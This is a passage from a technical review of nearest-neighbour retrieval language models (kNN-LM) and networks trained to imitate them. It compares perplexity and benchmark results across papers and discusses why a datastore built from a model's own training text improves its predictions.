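| With an ordinarily trained small model | 15.95 | 14.26 | 13.13 | 12.30 |
| With the imitation network | 13.36 | 12.25 | 11.53 | 10.93 |
| Base model fine-tuned on WikiText-103 | 14.76 | 12.78 | 11.10 | 10.16 |

The imitation network beats the datastore in every column, but the comparison favors the network because the researchers tuned its share of the final probability, to between 0.55 and 0.80, and fixed the datastore's share at 0.25. Nishida and colleagues' tuned datastore for GPT2-xl reached a perplexity of 10.74, slightly better than the imitation network, from nearly the same base perplexity.

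The imitation network and the ordinarily trained small model both have 124 million parameters and learned from WikiText-103, so comparing them should isolate the effect of imitation. The imitation network's advantage ranges from 1.37 perplexity points with GPT2-xl to 2.59 with GPT2-small. But the control seems too weak. Mixing it with GPT2-small gives a perplexity of 15.95, while fine-tuned GPT2-small gets 14.76 alone. A well-tuned mixture could have matched that by giving the fine-tuned model all the weight. The description of this control also refers to mixing logits, while the imitation network's mixture uses probabilities.

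Using 14.76 as the reference gives a more cautious estimate. Ordinary fine-tuning improves GPT2-small by 0.522 nats, and the mixture with the imitation network improves it by 0.622. Ordinary training on the same text can therefore provide at least 84% of the mixture's improvement. Imitation, the larger teacher and mixing two models together account for at most the other 16%.

The same comparison is possible for larger imitation networks, which the researchers also mixed with the original GPT2-small:

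| Network size | Ordinary fine-tuning, alone | Imitation network, mixed with GPT2-small |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14.76 | 13.36 |
| 345 million | 12.78 | 12.08 |
| 774 million | 11.10 | 11.67 |

The advantage halves at the middle size and reverses at the largest, even though the mixture has another 124 million parameters. Training time may explain part of this. Every network's compute budget equaled one pass through the text by a seven-billion-parameter model, which would allow about 56 passes with the smallest network but only nine with the largest. The researchers stopped ordinary training early to prevent overfitting. If neighbor targets delay overfitting, a small network could benefit from many more passes than the budget allows for a large one.

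The source of the targets also matters. Imitation networks of 124 million parameters, mixed with GPT2-small, scored 14.01 with targets from GPT2-small, 13.80 with targets from GPT2-medium and 13.77 with targets from GPT2-large. The main version, with targets from the fine-tuned GPT2-xl, scored 13.36, so some of its advantage over ordinary training comes from learning from a better model. In *MLP Memory*, by contrast, targets from the four sizes of GPT-2 gave almost identical scores, from 12.91 to 12.84.

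The imitation network can give the correct word a much higher probability than the neighbors it was trained to imitate. In a passage that mentions the actors "Mark Strong and Derek Jacobi", the base model gives "Jacobi" a probability of 0.12%, the neighbors give it 9.39%, and the imitation network gives it 68.94%. Imitation alone is unlikely to explain this gap. The training loss's term for the actual next word, or general knowledge from GPT2-small's original training, probably contributed.

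*Memory Decoder* also reports much larger improvements on specialized text. Its imitation network, which has half a billion parameters, lowered the average perplexity of Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical, financial and legal text from 14.30 to 4.06, and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 5.85 to 3.46. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights inside the base model, reached 7.55 with Qwen2.5-0.5B. A separate network with all its weights trained in the ordinary way would be a better control than LoRA, because the imitation network is also a complete language model with all its weights trained on the target text.

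### Imitation at a larger scale

In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained imitation networks with up to 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Their datastore held 207 billion tokens from the Pile, with duplicates removed. To make the searches feasible, they compressed each key from 4,096 numbers to 256 and split the index across many processors. They saved only the words with more than negligible probability, about 65 per context.

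They tested these networks with Pythia models, which had trained on the same collection. This is closer to the same-text case than the GPT-2 experiments, but they reported scores on 17 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, not perplexity.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 29.86 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 36.30 |
| Pythia-12B | 37.24 |
| Pythia-410M with 6.9B imitation network | 37.34 |
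| Pythia-6.9B with 6.9B imitation network | 37.79 |

Wei and colleagues emphasize that the smallest model, Pythia-410M, slightly outperforms Pythia-12B when combined with the largest imitation network, with 39% fewer parameters in total. But that network started as a fully trained Pythia-6.9B, which scores 36.30 by itself. Replacing Pythia-410M with Pythia-6.9B alone would already provide 6.44 of the 7.48 points gained, or 86%.

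The remaining point could come from imitation, from mixing two models, or from the second round of training on 300 billion tokens. Training Pythia-6.9B for another 300 billion tokens in the ordinary way would help separate these explanations, but the general-purpose experiments don't include that control.

In the experiments on specialized text, Wei and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter networks on each text collection, one by imitation and one in the ordinary way, with equal compute. They then mixed each network with the same frozen base models. BioInst is a set of biology tasks and LawBench is a set of legal tasks. Higher scores are better on both.

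| Added network | BioInst, 1.7B base | BioInst, 8B base | LawBench, 1.7B base | LawBench, 8B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.39 | 4.82 | 26.86 | 32.67 |
| Ordinary training | 13.00 | 11.31 | 29.10 | 37.98 |
| Imitation | 23.21 | 20.02 | 30.78 | 41.91 |

This is the best evidence that imitation itself helps, since the two networks are the same size and use the same data, training compute and mixing method. The network trained in the ordinary way achieves about 43% of the imitation network's improvement on BioInst and 57% on LawBench, with either base model.

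The remaining difference is that the imitation network had a larger teacher, since the neighbor distributions came from a four-billion-parameter model that had also trained on the specialized text. Training a third network on the larger model's own predictions would show whether the neighbors matter or any good soft labels would work as well. Xu and colleagues tested labels from the base model itself, which couldn't offer the advantage of a larger teacher.

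Wei and colleagues also tested how closely the biology network matched its targets. On 1,024 contexts from its training data, the network's most likely word matched the neighbors' 87% of the time, and on average 8% of its probability would have to move to make the two distributions identical. Because the network had trained on these contexts, the result shows that it learned its targets, but not that it would agree with a real search on new text.

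The imitation network also reproduced more of its training text than the ordinarily trained one. Given the start of an answer from the biology data, it produced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the other network. When the test instead hid a four-word phrase, the figures were 56.5% and 22.6%. Each of the imitation network's training targets leaves out the passage it belongs to, but many answers in this collection use similar wording, so the neighbors often repeat the same phrases. Among the 30 sixteen-token continuations that occurred only once, the imitation network reproduced 11 and the other network 6, too few to be sure of a difference.

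A network can memorize a good deal of its training text and still be useful in a mixture, unlike the overfitted models. The exact figures don't show that memorization causes the better benchmark scores, because learning the collection's usual phrasing could cause both.

### How much of the gain needs no retrieval

The following results all come from WikiText-103. Each uses a base model and a second predictor trained on the same text, and the second predictor doesn't search for neighbors when it makes a prediction.

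| Second predictor | Improvement in perplexity | Datastore's improvement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted model (Xu and colleagues) | 0.018 | 2.576 | under 1% |
| Model without dropout (Khandelwal and colleagues) | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Network trained on keys (Chiang and colleagues) | 1.45 | 3.21 | 45% |
| Output matrix on the attention-side state (Xu and colleagues) | 1.397 | 2.576 | 54% |
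| Second language model (Xu and colleagues) | 2.809 | 2.576 | 109% |

Small networks that reuse the base model's hidden states get about half of the gain, and a complete second model gets all of it. However, results from the larger ensembles suggest that the second model helps for partly different reasons.

Imitation networks are harder to place in this table because most of their published perplexities were measured with a base model that hadn't trained on the target text. The curves in *MLP Memory* give a rough indication of where they belong. At 1.5 billion parameters, the curve for the combined system predicts a perplexity of 9.4, well below the 11.25 measured for the original GPT2-large with a network of about the same size. The base models used for the curve had therefore probably trained on WikiText-103 too.

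If so, the imitation network lowered GPT2-large's perplexity from 10.43 to about 9.4, as much as the datastore did. But the other curve predicts 9.6 for an ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters, so making the base model larger would have given most of that improvement.

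## Learning from sentences with irrelevant detail

If a second predictor with no retrieval can recover much of the same-text gain, the base model must have failed to learn something from its training text. Chiang and colleagues proposed that this happens because training sentences often contain details irrelevant to the next word, and a model trained on such sentences predicts the word less well when those details are missing. In an experiment with invented facts, adding a datastore reduced this problem by only about a sixth.

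### How irrelevant detail could produce the gain

Chiang and colleagues call a sentence over-specified if removing part of it would not change how likely the continuation is. Their example is "I was drunk when I left the party, so it was dangerous to drive". Only being drunk makes driving dangerous here, so a good model should predict the same ending after "I was drunk, so it was". But the training loss depends only on the prediction after the full context, and a model can get that right by linking the ending to the drinking, the party or both together.

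A datastore built from the training text could help because the query computed from the shorter version of a sentence only has to be closer to the full sentence's stored key than to most other keys. The stored value then supplies the ending. This would also explain why overfitted models, which memorize sentences with all their details, are such poor substitutes for a datastore.

The formula for the neighbor distribution suggests one way a lookup could tolerate missing details. If leaving out a detail adds about the same amount to the squared distance from every retrieved key, that amount cancels in the softmax. A trained output layer may be more sensitive to the missing detail, because training can make a detail raise some words' scores much more than others'. This explanation is only a possibility, and Chiang and colleagues say that the mechanism "remains unclear".

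### The Macondo dataset

To test the idea, they generated a dataset called Macondo. It has 500 invented villagers, of whom 100 have one child, 100 have two, and so on up to five. Every villager has a unique full name, and every child has a different single-token first name.

A typical training sentence is "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery". The middle clause gives a randomly chosen detail about the villager, such as a birth year, university or former employer. The test sentence is just "Sal Gougis is the parent of Montgomery". The dataset has 1,500 examples and 1,500 parent-child pairs, so each pair apparently occurs in only one training sentence.

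The test sentence doesn't indicate which child comes next, so the best possible model gives each of a villager's $n$ children a probability of $1/n$. Its log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct name) is $\ln(1/n)$, which averages −0.96 over the five groups.

For villagers with several children, however, the supposedly irrelevant details can help during training. In one sentence, Bethanne Renneisen graduated from Kocaeli Health and Technology University and is the parent of Bryant. In another, she used to work for Fox Broadcasting Company and is the parent of Hayward. A model can lower its training loss by learning which detail goes with which child, but that clue is missing from the test. The effect of a detail that never helped can therefore be measured only on villagers with one child.

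### Results for GPT-2 XL

Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the training sentences and measured the log-likelihood of the children's names in the test sentences, averaged over five random seeds. Each training step used four sentences, so 4,000 steps are about 11 passes through the data.

| Training steps | Base model | With neighbors | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.75 | −7.62 | 3.13 |
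| 2,000 | −3.91 | −2.67 | 1.24 |
| 4,000 | **−2.78** | **−2.47** | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | −3.02 | −2.77 | 0.25 |
| 8,000 | −3.28 | −2.94 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | −3.09 | −3.02 | 0.07 |
| 12,000 | −3.17 | −3.00 | 0.17 |
| 14,000 | −3.44 | −3.11 | 0.33 |
| 16,000 | −3.50 | −3.17 | 0.33 |

The large gain at step 0 comes from new information in the datastore, not from irrelevant detail. GPT-2 XL has not yet seen any of the villagers, and it predicts about as well as a random guess from its whole vocabulary. The datastore adds, among other things, that the next word is a child's name. If λ was 0.25, as in the WikiText experiments, mixing in a random guess among the 1,500 names would by itself raise the log-likelihood to −8.7. The gain at 2,000 steps may also come partly from facts that the base model has not finished learning.

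Both systems do best at 4,000 steps. There, the neighbors raise the geometric mean of the correct names' probabilities from 6.2% to 8.5%, compared with 38% for the ideal model. They close 0.31 nats of a 1.82-nat gap, or about a sixth. The results at that step differ by number of children:

| Children | Ideal | Base model | With neighbors | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.93 | −1.09 | none (gap widens) |
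| 2 | −0.69 | −2.59 | −2.22 | 20% |
| 3 | −1.10 | −3.27 | −2.81 | 21% |
| 4 | −1.39 | −3.46 | −3.07 | 19% |
| 5 | −1.61 | −3.63 | −3.19 | 22% |

Villagers with one child test the hypothesis most directly, but the neighbors never help much for this group and make predictions worse at some steps. Averaged over the seven measurements from 4,000 steps onward, the neighbors improve the group's log-likelihood by only 0.05 nats, compared with 0.49 for villagers with two children. Perhaps the base model gives too much probability to one sibling and the neighbors spread it more evenly. That would be a real improvement, but a different one from recovering a fact when a detail is missing.

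The lookup must also fail often. Suppose again that λ was 0.25. If the neighbor distribution gave every child the ideal probability, the mixture's average log-likelihood would be at least $\ln 0.25 - 0.96 = -2.34$, even if the base model contributed nothing. The actual average was lower, at −2.47.

The GPT-2 XL experiment also lacks a version in which the training sentences have no added clause, so it doesn't show how much of the base model's error comes from the missing detail and how much from other problems, such as overfitting to a small dataset.

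### Other models from 2023

Chiang and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-2 small and with Mistral 7B, which they fine-tuned for 30 passes using LoRA. They reported these results only as curves. In both cases the neighbors helped but did not close the gap to the ideal, and GPT-2 XL did not do much better than the smaller GPT-2.

Chiang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, on a version of the dataset rewritten as questions and answers about 125 villagers with two children each. A training question asked for the child of a villager and added a detail, such as the year the villager married, while the test question gave only the villager's name. After fine-tuning, the model still had a higher loss on the test questions than when it was trained on them directly, so it could learn the answers when the wording matched. The comparison doesn't completely isolate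 the effect of the missing detail, because training on the test questions also removes any clue that distinguishes two siblings.

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the problem may be a fundamental limitation of language model training and that larger models alone would not solve it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from four models, all now several generations old. The experiments show that the failure persisted in some larger models of the time, but they don't show how it changes with size or whether it occurs in current models.

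### A trained network does better than the neighbors

On Macondo, the network trained on the datastore's keys did much better than the datastore, the opposite of its WikiText result. Chiang and colleagues trained it for 10 passes over the stored pairs and mixed its predictions with the base model's.

| System | Perplexity on Macondo |
|---|---|
| Base model | 19.66 |
| Base model and datastore | 17.69 |
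| Base model and trained network | 10.76 |

The paper doesn't state which model or training step these figures come from, and the first two don't match any row of the GPT-2 XL results. The datastore improves on the base model by 0.11 nats, and the network improves on it by 0.60 nats.

The paper describes the network as closing the generalization gap, but measured in nats, the network closes only roughly a third of the gap to a perfect model, and the datastore about a twentieth. A perfect model would have a perplexity of about 2.6, or 3.4 if villagers with more children are given more weight.

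The base model's hidden states therefore contain information about the children that its own output doesn't use well, and the network can extract some of it without a lookup. If irrelevant detail were the main reason a datastore helps on WikiText, one might expect the network to match the datastore there too, but it got less than half of the datastore's gain. However, a network large enough to learn 1,500 invented facts may still be too small for WikiText-103.

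### Related failures in trained models

Experiments with other invented facts support the claim about trained weights, although none of them mixes in a neighbor distribution.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts in a fixed order: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the hidden states at different points in the text. With one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy on the employer was only about 2% until the point just before the employer's name, where it rose to nearly 100%.

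So the model had associated the employer with the whole preceding passage rather than with the person's name. After Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people, it correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half. Accuracy was higher, at 33%, for birth dates, which came directly after the name. Training on five biographies per person, with varied wording and sentence order, raised overall accuracy to 96.6%.

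This is close to what Chiang and colleagues describe, because unrelated facts became part of the cue for the next one. It also suggests the problem should be milder in ordinary text, which often repeats a fact in different surroundings. Training on varied biographies of some people even improved answers about people who had only one biography. A model trained on Wikipedia might benefit in the same way, but Macondo doesn't state any fact in more than one way.

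Rewording a prompt can prevent a model from recalling a fact even when no detail is missing. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, fine-tuned two copies of Pythia-410M on identical statements such as "The capital of X is Y". One copy had previously been trained on other capitals in five different wordings, and the other had been trained on them only as statements. After fine-tuning, both completed the new statements almost perfectly. When prompted with "- Capital of X:" instead, the first copy named the right city 97.7% of the time and the second never did.

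They traced the failure to the hidden state just before the answer. Replacing one layer's state at that position with the state from the familiar wording raised the second copy's accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A kNN-LM's query is also a hidden state from that position. In the copy that failed, the states for the two wordings became less similar in later layers, where a kNN-LM usually gets its keys. A change in wording that makes the trained weights fail could therefore make the lookup fail too, which may be one reason the neighbors helped so little on Macondo.

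Jang and colleagues found that recall depended mainly on the last few words before the answer, and placing an unrelated 30-token passage at the beginning made no difference. Macondo's training and test sentences both end in "is the parent of". The two results are compatible because Macondo's test sentences omit a detail that was present in training, while Jang and colleagues added a passage that was not.

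Retrieved examples can correct some failures of this general kind. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on invented relations between pairs of entities and tested them on held-out reversals, such as going from "Plato taught Aristotle" to "Who taught Aristotle?" The ordinary model almost always failed. A model given the relevant training text in its context did very well, but the experimenters made sure the retrieved passages included this text. A kNN-LM couldn't make the same inference by lookup, because it stores "Aristotle" as the word after "Plato taught", not "Plato" as the word after a question about Aristotle. Removing an irrelevant detail is easier because the right word is already stored as the value.

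### From invented villagers to Wikipedia

In Macondo, every training sentence contains an added detail, and every test sentence omits it. Wikipedia has no such regular difference between training and test articles. Chiang and colleagues didn't measure how often a test passage lacks an irrelevant detail from the corresponding training sentence, or how much of the WikiText gain comes from such cases. None of the later experiments described here measured this either.

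The closest measurement is of how much context a prediction needs. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected tokens that a model with seven or eight billion parameters predicted correctly and confidently, then shortened the context. In six English text collections, including WikiText-103, at least three quarters of these tokens needed no more than the last 96 tokens of context, so much of the earlier text was not needed to predict the right word. But they removed distant text, not single phrases, and tested only words the model already predicted well. When they required the whole predicted distribution to stay nearly the same, the models often needed much more context.

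Some of the published kNN-LM examples could involve irrelevant detail. In the rugby example, the closest stored sentence names Warbrick, but the test sentence doesn't. Training on the stored sentence may have made the base model rely too much on his name to predict "development", though the low probability it gave the word in the test sentence may have other causes.

Irrelevant detail is less likely to be the main explanation on WikiText-103 because most of the gain there comes from near-repeated passages, which often keep many of their original details. Missing details could matter more in the collection of books, where most of the gain remains after the overlaps are removed.

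If a lookup worked by canceling out irrelevant details, several neighbors with different details should help more than one. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, 16 neighbors did better than both one and 1,024 on all six sets of grammatical contrasts with rare words. But on WikiText-103, a single neighbor with a well-chosen weight provided most of the gain.

A more direct test would be to train a new base model on WikiText-103 plus copies of training sentences with the irrelevant clauses removed, and a second model on WikiText-103 plus the same number of paraphrases that keep those clauses. If over-specification is important, a datastore built from the original text should improve the first model less than the second.

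## How the gain changes with the stored text, the base model and the task

An explanation of the kNN-LM's gain should also predict how the gain varies. The gain is largest when the datastore holds text the base model has never seen, and it shrinks as the base model gets larger. It mostly disappears when researchers evaluate generated text or question answering instead of perplexity.

### Storing new text

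Khandelwal and colleagues got their largest improvements from new-text datastores. In one experiment, they trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of nearly 3 billion tokens. In another, they trained a model on those 3 billion tokens and gave it a datastore built from the 700-million-token Toronto Books Corpus. The table compares the results with those from two same-text datastores.

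| Base model trained on | Stored text | Test text | Base model | kNN-LM | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | same text | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 | 0.146 |
| Books | same text | books | 11.89 | 10.89 | 0.088 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 | 0.355 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | books | books | 34.84 | 20.47 | 0.532 |

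The two larger gains can be explained by information that the datastore supplied and the base model lacked. They are therefore compatible with every explanation of the same-text gain and aren't evidence for one over another.

In the Wikipedia experiment, storing the text worked better than training on it. A model of the same size trained on all 3 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 15.17, and a datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat it. Perplexity was still falling when the datastore reached 3 billion tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested training on smaller collections to learn good hidden states and putting the rest of the text in the datastore.

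However, the fully trained model may have been a weak baseline. It had only 247 million parameters, and it received twice as many training updates as the original design for nearly 29 times as much text. If the amount of text per update stayed the same, it was trained on each passage about a fourteenth as often. A larger model or longer training could have learned more from the text. The experiment also lacks a kNN-LM whose base model and datastore both use all 3 billion tokens, which would show how much of the gain remains when the base model has been trained on all the text.

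A model trained on the books reached a perplexity of 11.89. Giving the Wikipedia model a datastore of the books closed only about half of the gap in nats between the two models. The Wikipedia model still computed the keys and queries, and its hidden states may not distinguish well between passages of fiction.

The best interpolation weight also depends on the stored text. It was 0.25 on WikiText-103 and 0.65 for the Wikipedia model with stored books, and it rose with datastore size in the 3-billion-token experiment. When none of the retrieved neighbors has the correct next token, a weight of 0.65 adds 1.05 nats to the loss, compared with 0.29 for a weight of 0.25. Such a high weight improves perplexity overall only because the base model predicts books so badly.

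### Storing the wrong text

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush paired three models with two datastores, one with 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other with 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. They measured perplexity per word so that the models could be compared.

| Base model | Test text | Alone | Matching datastore | Other datastore |
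|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wikipedia | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wikipedia | 9.70 | 9.32 | 10.37 |
| Mistral-7B | Wikipedia | 9.72 | 9.29 | 10.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | mathematics | 7.90 | 7.23 | 8.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | mathematics | 5.36 | 5.22 | 6.03 |
| Mistral-7B | mathematics | 5.64 | 5.59 | 6.41 |

A datastore of non-matching text made every model worse, even though it still provided hundreds of millions of extra rows, a different hidden state, approximate search, an adjusted temperature and a second distribution to average. These features therefore can't produce the gain without relevant text. The losses are less informative, because the interpolation weight of 0.1 or 0.2 was chosen for the matching text. A weight of zero would have avoided any loss.

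Geng, Zhao and Rush also repeated the measurement after removing every test document that shared eight consecutive words with the datastore. On Wikipedia, Llama-2's gain fell from 0.087 nats per word to 0.013, and Llama-3's from 0.040 to 0.026. Mistral's gain of 0.045 became a loss of 0.011. In mathematics, Llama-2's gain fell only from 0.089 to 0.083.

This agrees with the earlier finding that repeated passages matter a lot on Wikipedia and less elsewhere. But the filter also left harder documents, since Llama-2's own perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 10.63 to 13.63. Part of the change could come from having different articles.

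### Larger base models

Xu and colleagues added datastores to four models from the GPT-2 family and found smaller gains for larger models. The datastore lowered perplexity by 3.41 points for the model with 82 million parameters, but by only 0.80 points for the one with 774 million.

Measuring the gain in perplexity points exaggerates this trend. A gain of 0.1 nats lowers a perplexity of 18.25 by 1.74 points but a perplexity of 10.56 by only 1.00, so a better base model shows a smaller improvement in points even when its gain in nats is the same. The table converts the results to nats and adds a similar series from *Memory Decoder*.

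| Base model | Parameters | Xu and colleagues | Gain in nats | *Memory Decoder* | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 18.25 → 14.84 | 0.207 | | |
| GPT2-small | about 120 million | 14.84 → 12.55 | 0.168 | 24.89 → 15.62 | 0.466 |
| GPT2-medium | 345 million | 11.55 → 10.37 | 0.108 | 18.29 → 12.95 | 0.345 |
| GPT2-large | 774 million | 10.56 → 9.76 | 0.079 | 15.80 → 12.21 | 0.258 |
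| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | | | 14.39 → 11.30 | 0.242 |

The two series start from very different perplexities for the same models. Xu and colleagues describe their models only as pretrained, but their GPT2-small results match those Wang and colleagues report for a version fine-tuned on WikiText-103, so the Xu series probably measures the same-text gain. *Memory Decoder* used the original GPT-2 models, which were not trained on Wikipedia, so its series measures the new-text gain. Both gains shrink as the models get larger, and the same-text gain falls by slightly more than half from GPT2-small to GPT2-large.

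Most of the proposed explanations predict some decline:

| Explanation | Expected effect of a larger base model |
|---|---|
| Two different hidden states | Smaller gain if the two states become more alike |
| Softmax bottleneck | Smaller gain as the hidden states get wider |
| Search errors and temperature | No clear trend once the temperature is tuned |
| Averaging two predictors | Smaller gain because fewer errors remain to correct |
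| Memory for particular passages | Smaller gain because the weights retain more text |
| Irrelevant detail in training | Similar gain if larger models have the same problem |

The series is some evidence against two of these explanations. DistilGPT2 gains 0.039 nats more than GPT2-small, and the width of the output layer can't explain the difference because both models have the same vocabulary and the same hidden-state width (768). If learning from irrelevant detail causes the same loss at every model size, and the datastore always recovers the same share of it, this part of the gain can't exceed the 0.079 nats measured for GPT2-large, which is less than half of GPT2-small's gain.

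The averaging, memory and hidden-state explanations are all consistent with this trend. Li and colleagues also found that the attention-side and output states differ much less in spread in GPT2-large than in GPT2-small, which fits the hidden-state explanation. But the trend can't show which explanation is right, because several of them predict it.

Temperature also makes the size of the decline uncertain. *Memory Decoder* used a temperature of 1 for the two smaller models and 13 for the two larger ones, which suggests that typical distances change a lot with model size. A single temperature would then suit some models better than others. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* reports a gain of 0.291 nats for GPT2-XL with tuned settings, more than *Memory Decoder* found for GPT2-large. For a fine-tuned GPT2-large, the figures in *MLP Memory* imply a same-text gain of 0.101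 nats instead of 0.079.

Xu and colleagues' own 268-million-parameter model gained 0.126 nats, which is between the gains of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, as expected from its size. It trained only on WikiText-103, while the GPT-2 models had also trained on a large amount of web text, so extra pretraining doesn't seem to have removed the gain. The comparison is rough because its vocabulary differs from theirs.

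### Newer models

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* has the best available perplexity measurements for newer models. Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, gained less than half as much on Wikipedia as Llama-2-7B, which is nearly the same size but was trained on much less text, so the amount of training may matter as well as the number of parameters. The developers haven't published the training text, so these results don't cleanly measure either kind of gain. The models had probably seen most of Wikipedia, but perhaps not the exact stored text.

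*Memory Decoder* tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it used a network trained to imitate nearest-neighbor retrieval instead of a datastore. No one appears to have published a same-text measurement for a large model from 2024 to 2026, or any kNN-LM perplexity for a model released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the same-text gain is still worth having in current models.

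Storage is one obstacle. *MLP Memory* puts the datastore for 5 billion tokens at 40 terabytes with a seven-billion-parameter model. At that rate, if a model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, a datastore built from the model's own training text would take up 120 petabytes before compression. A smaller experiment could still answer the question by training several modern models on the same small collection of text and tuning the temperature for each.

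### Generated text

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang and colleagues tested whether a kNN-LM generates better text as well as predicting it better. They gave each model the first 100 tokens of 5,000 WikiText-103 passages and had it generate the next 150 tokens of each. They tested the fine-tuned GPT2-small with its same-text datastore, and TRIME, a related system whose language model is trained to use retrieval.

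| Measure | Better | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with datastore | TRIME without datastore | TRIME with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human text overall (MAUVE) | higher | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Perplexity of the output under GPT-3 | lower | 13.1 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| Fit between opening and continuation (RankGen) | higher | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| Overlap with names in the real continuation | higher | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
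| Repetition | lower | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Retrieval reduced repetition slightly, but no other measure improved for both systems. The small rise in MAUVE for GPT-2 depended on the sampling method. When GPT-2 sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, retrieval lowered MAUVE from 0.807 to 0.793.

Three English teachers and editors then compared 45 pairs of continuations from GPT-2 with and without the datastore. They preferred the base model's text 51% of the time and the kNN-LM's 49%. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, and they called the choice difficult in 37% of cases. With 135 judgments, the margin of error is at least eight percentage points. This rules out a large advantage for either system, but a modest one is still possible.

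### Why better predictions don't produce better text

Much of the perplexity gain comes from words that would make little difference to generated text. In Khandelwal and colleagues' Gallipoli example, retrieval greatly improved the log-loss on "honour" but raised the word's probability only to about 27%. Sampling from the mixture would still produce another word about 73% of the time, and the text would be no worse if that word made sense.

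The losses can matter more in generation than in perplexity. Sampling from a mixture with $\lambda = 0.25$ amounts to drawing a quarter of the tokens from the neighbor distribution alone, or about 37 tokens in a continuation of 150. This is only approximate for Wang and colleagues' system, which cuts off the least likely words before sampling. One badly chosen name or date can spoil the sentences after it. Wang and colleagues similarly proposed that large improvements on a minority of tokens get lost among slightly worse predictions for the other 58%.

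Generation also changes the query. The base model computes each query from human-written text when researchers measure perplexity, but partly from its own earlier output during generation. That output may contain mistakes or odd phrasing unlike anything in the datastore. Wang and colleagues found that as the generated text got longer, the neighbor distribution's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, grew faster than the base model's, and the two distributions differed more and more.

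This fits their suggestion that retrieval becomes less reliable on the model's own text, but a flatter distribution isn't necessarily worse. Measuring the same quantities along human-written continuations would show how much of the change comes from generated queries and how much from length. Wang and colleagues also note that they used values of $\lambda$ and temperature chosen for perplexity, and other values might suit generation better.

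### Questions and reasoning

Geng, Zhao and Rush tested their three models on 20 tasks. Nine were classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and they expected a model to solve these by matching patterns. Six were knowledge tasks, including Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google) and HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from different articles). The other five tested reasoning, including common sense and mathematics. The table shows the average change in score from adding the general datastore.

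| Tasks | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classification tasks | +0.67 | +0.13 | −0.27 |
| Six knowledge tasks | −0.96 | −0.64 | −0.39 |
| Five other reasoning tasks | −0.30 | −0.78 | −0.23 |

On the knowledge tasks, scores fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, even though the same datastore lowered every model's perplexity on Wikipedia. The mathematics textbooks didn't reliably help with arithmetic either. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they lowered Llama-2's score from 14.83 to 13.48 and raised Mistral's from 36.30 to 36.60.

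Geng, Zhao and Rush concluded that kNN-LMs do well on tasks that depend on memory and badly on those that require reasoning. The harm to reasoning is consistent but small, and the benefit on classification doesn't extend to Mistral. A larger datastore may remove some of the harm. *MLP Memory* reports that with a datastore of about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, average scores on five sets of questions rose only slightly, from 32.81 to 33.16 for Llama-2 and from 32.12 to 32.57 for Mistral.

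In one published failure, retrieval replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the base model correctly answered Tesco. The kNN-LM answered Asda because the search had found a passage in which "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda". The hidden states matched on the need for a supermarket's name, but not on the requirement that the chain be the largest.

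Geng, Zhao and Rush tested whether poor retrieval was the only problem by adding the test questions and their answers to the datastore, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbors. The baseline scores match those of Llama-3-8B.

| Task | Perplexity of the answer, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 255.76 → 9.41 | 55.80 → 95.60 |
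| Natural Questions | 112.56 → 8.91 | 23.64 → 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 → 8.15 | 25.14 → 49.85 |

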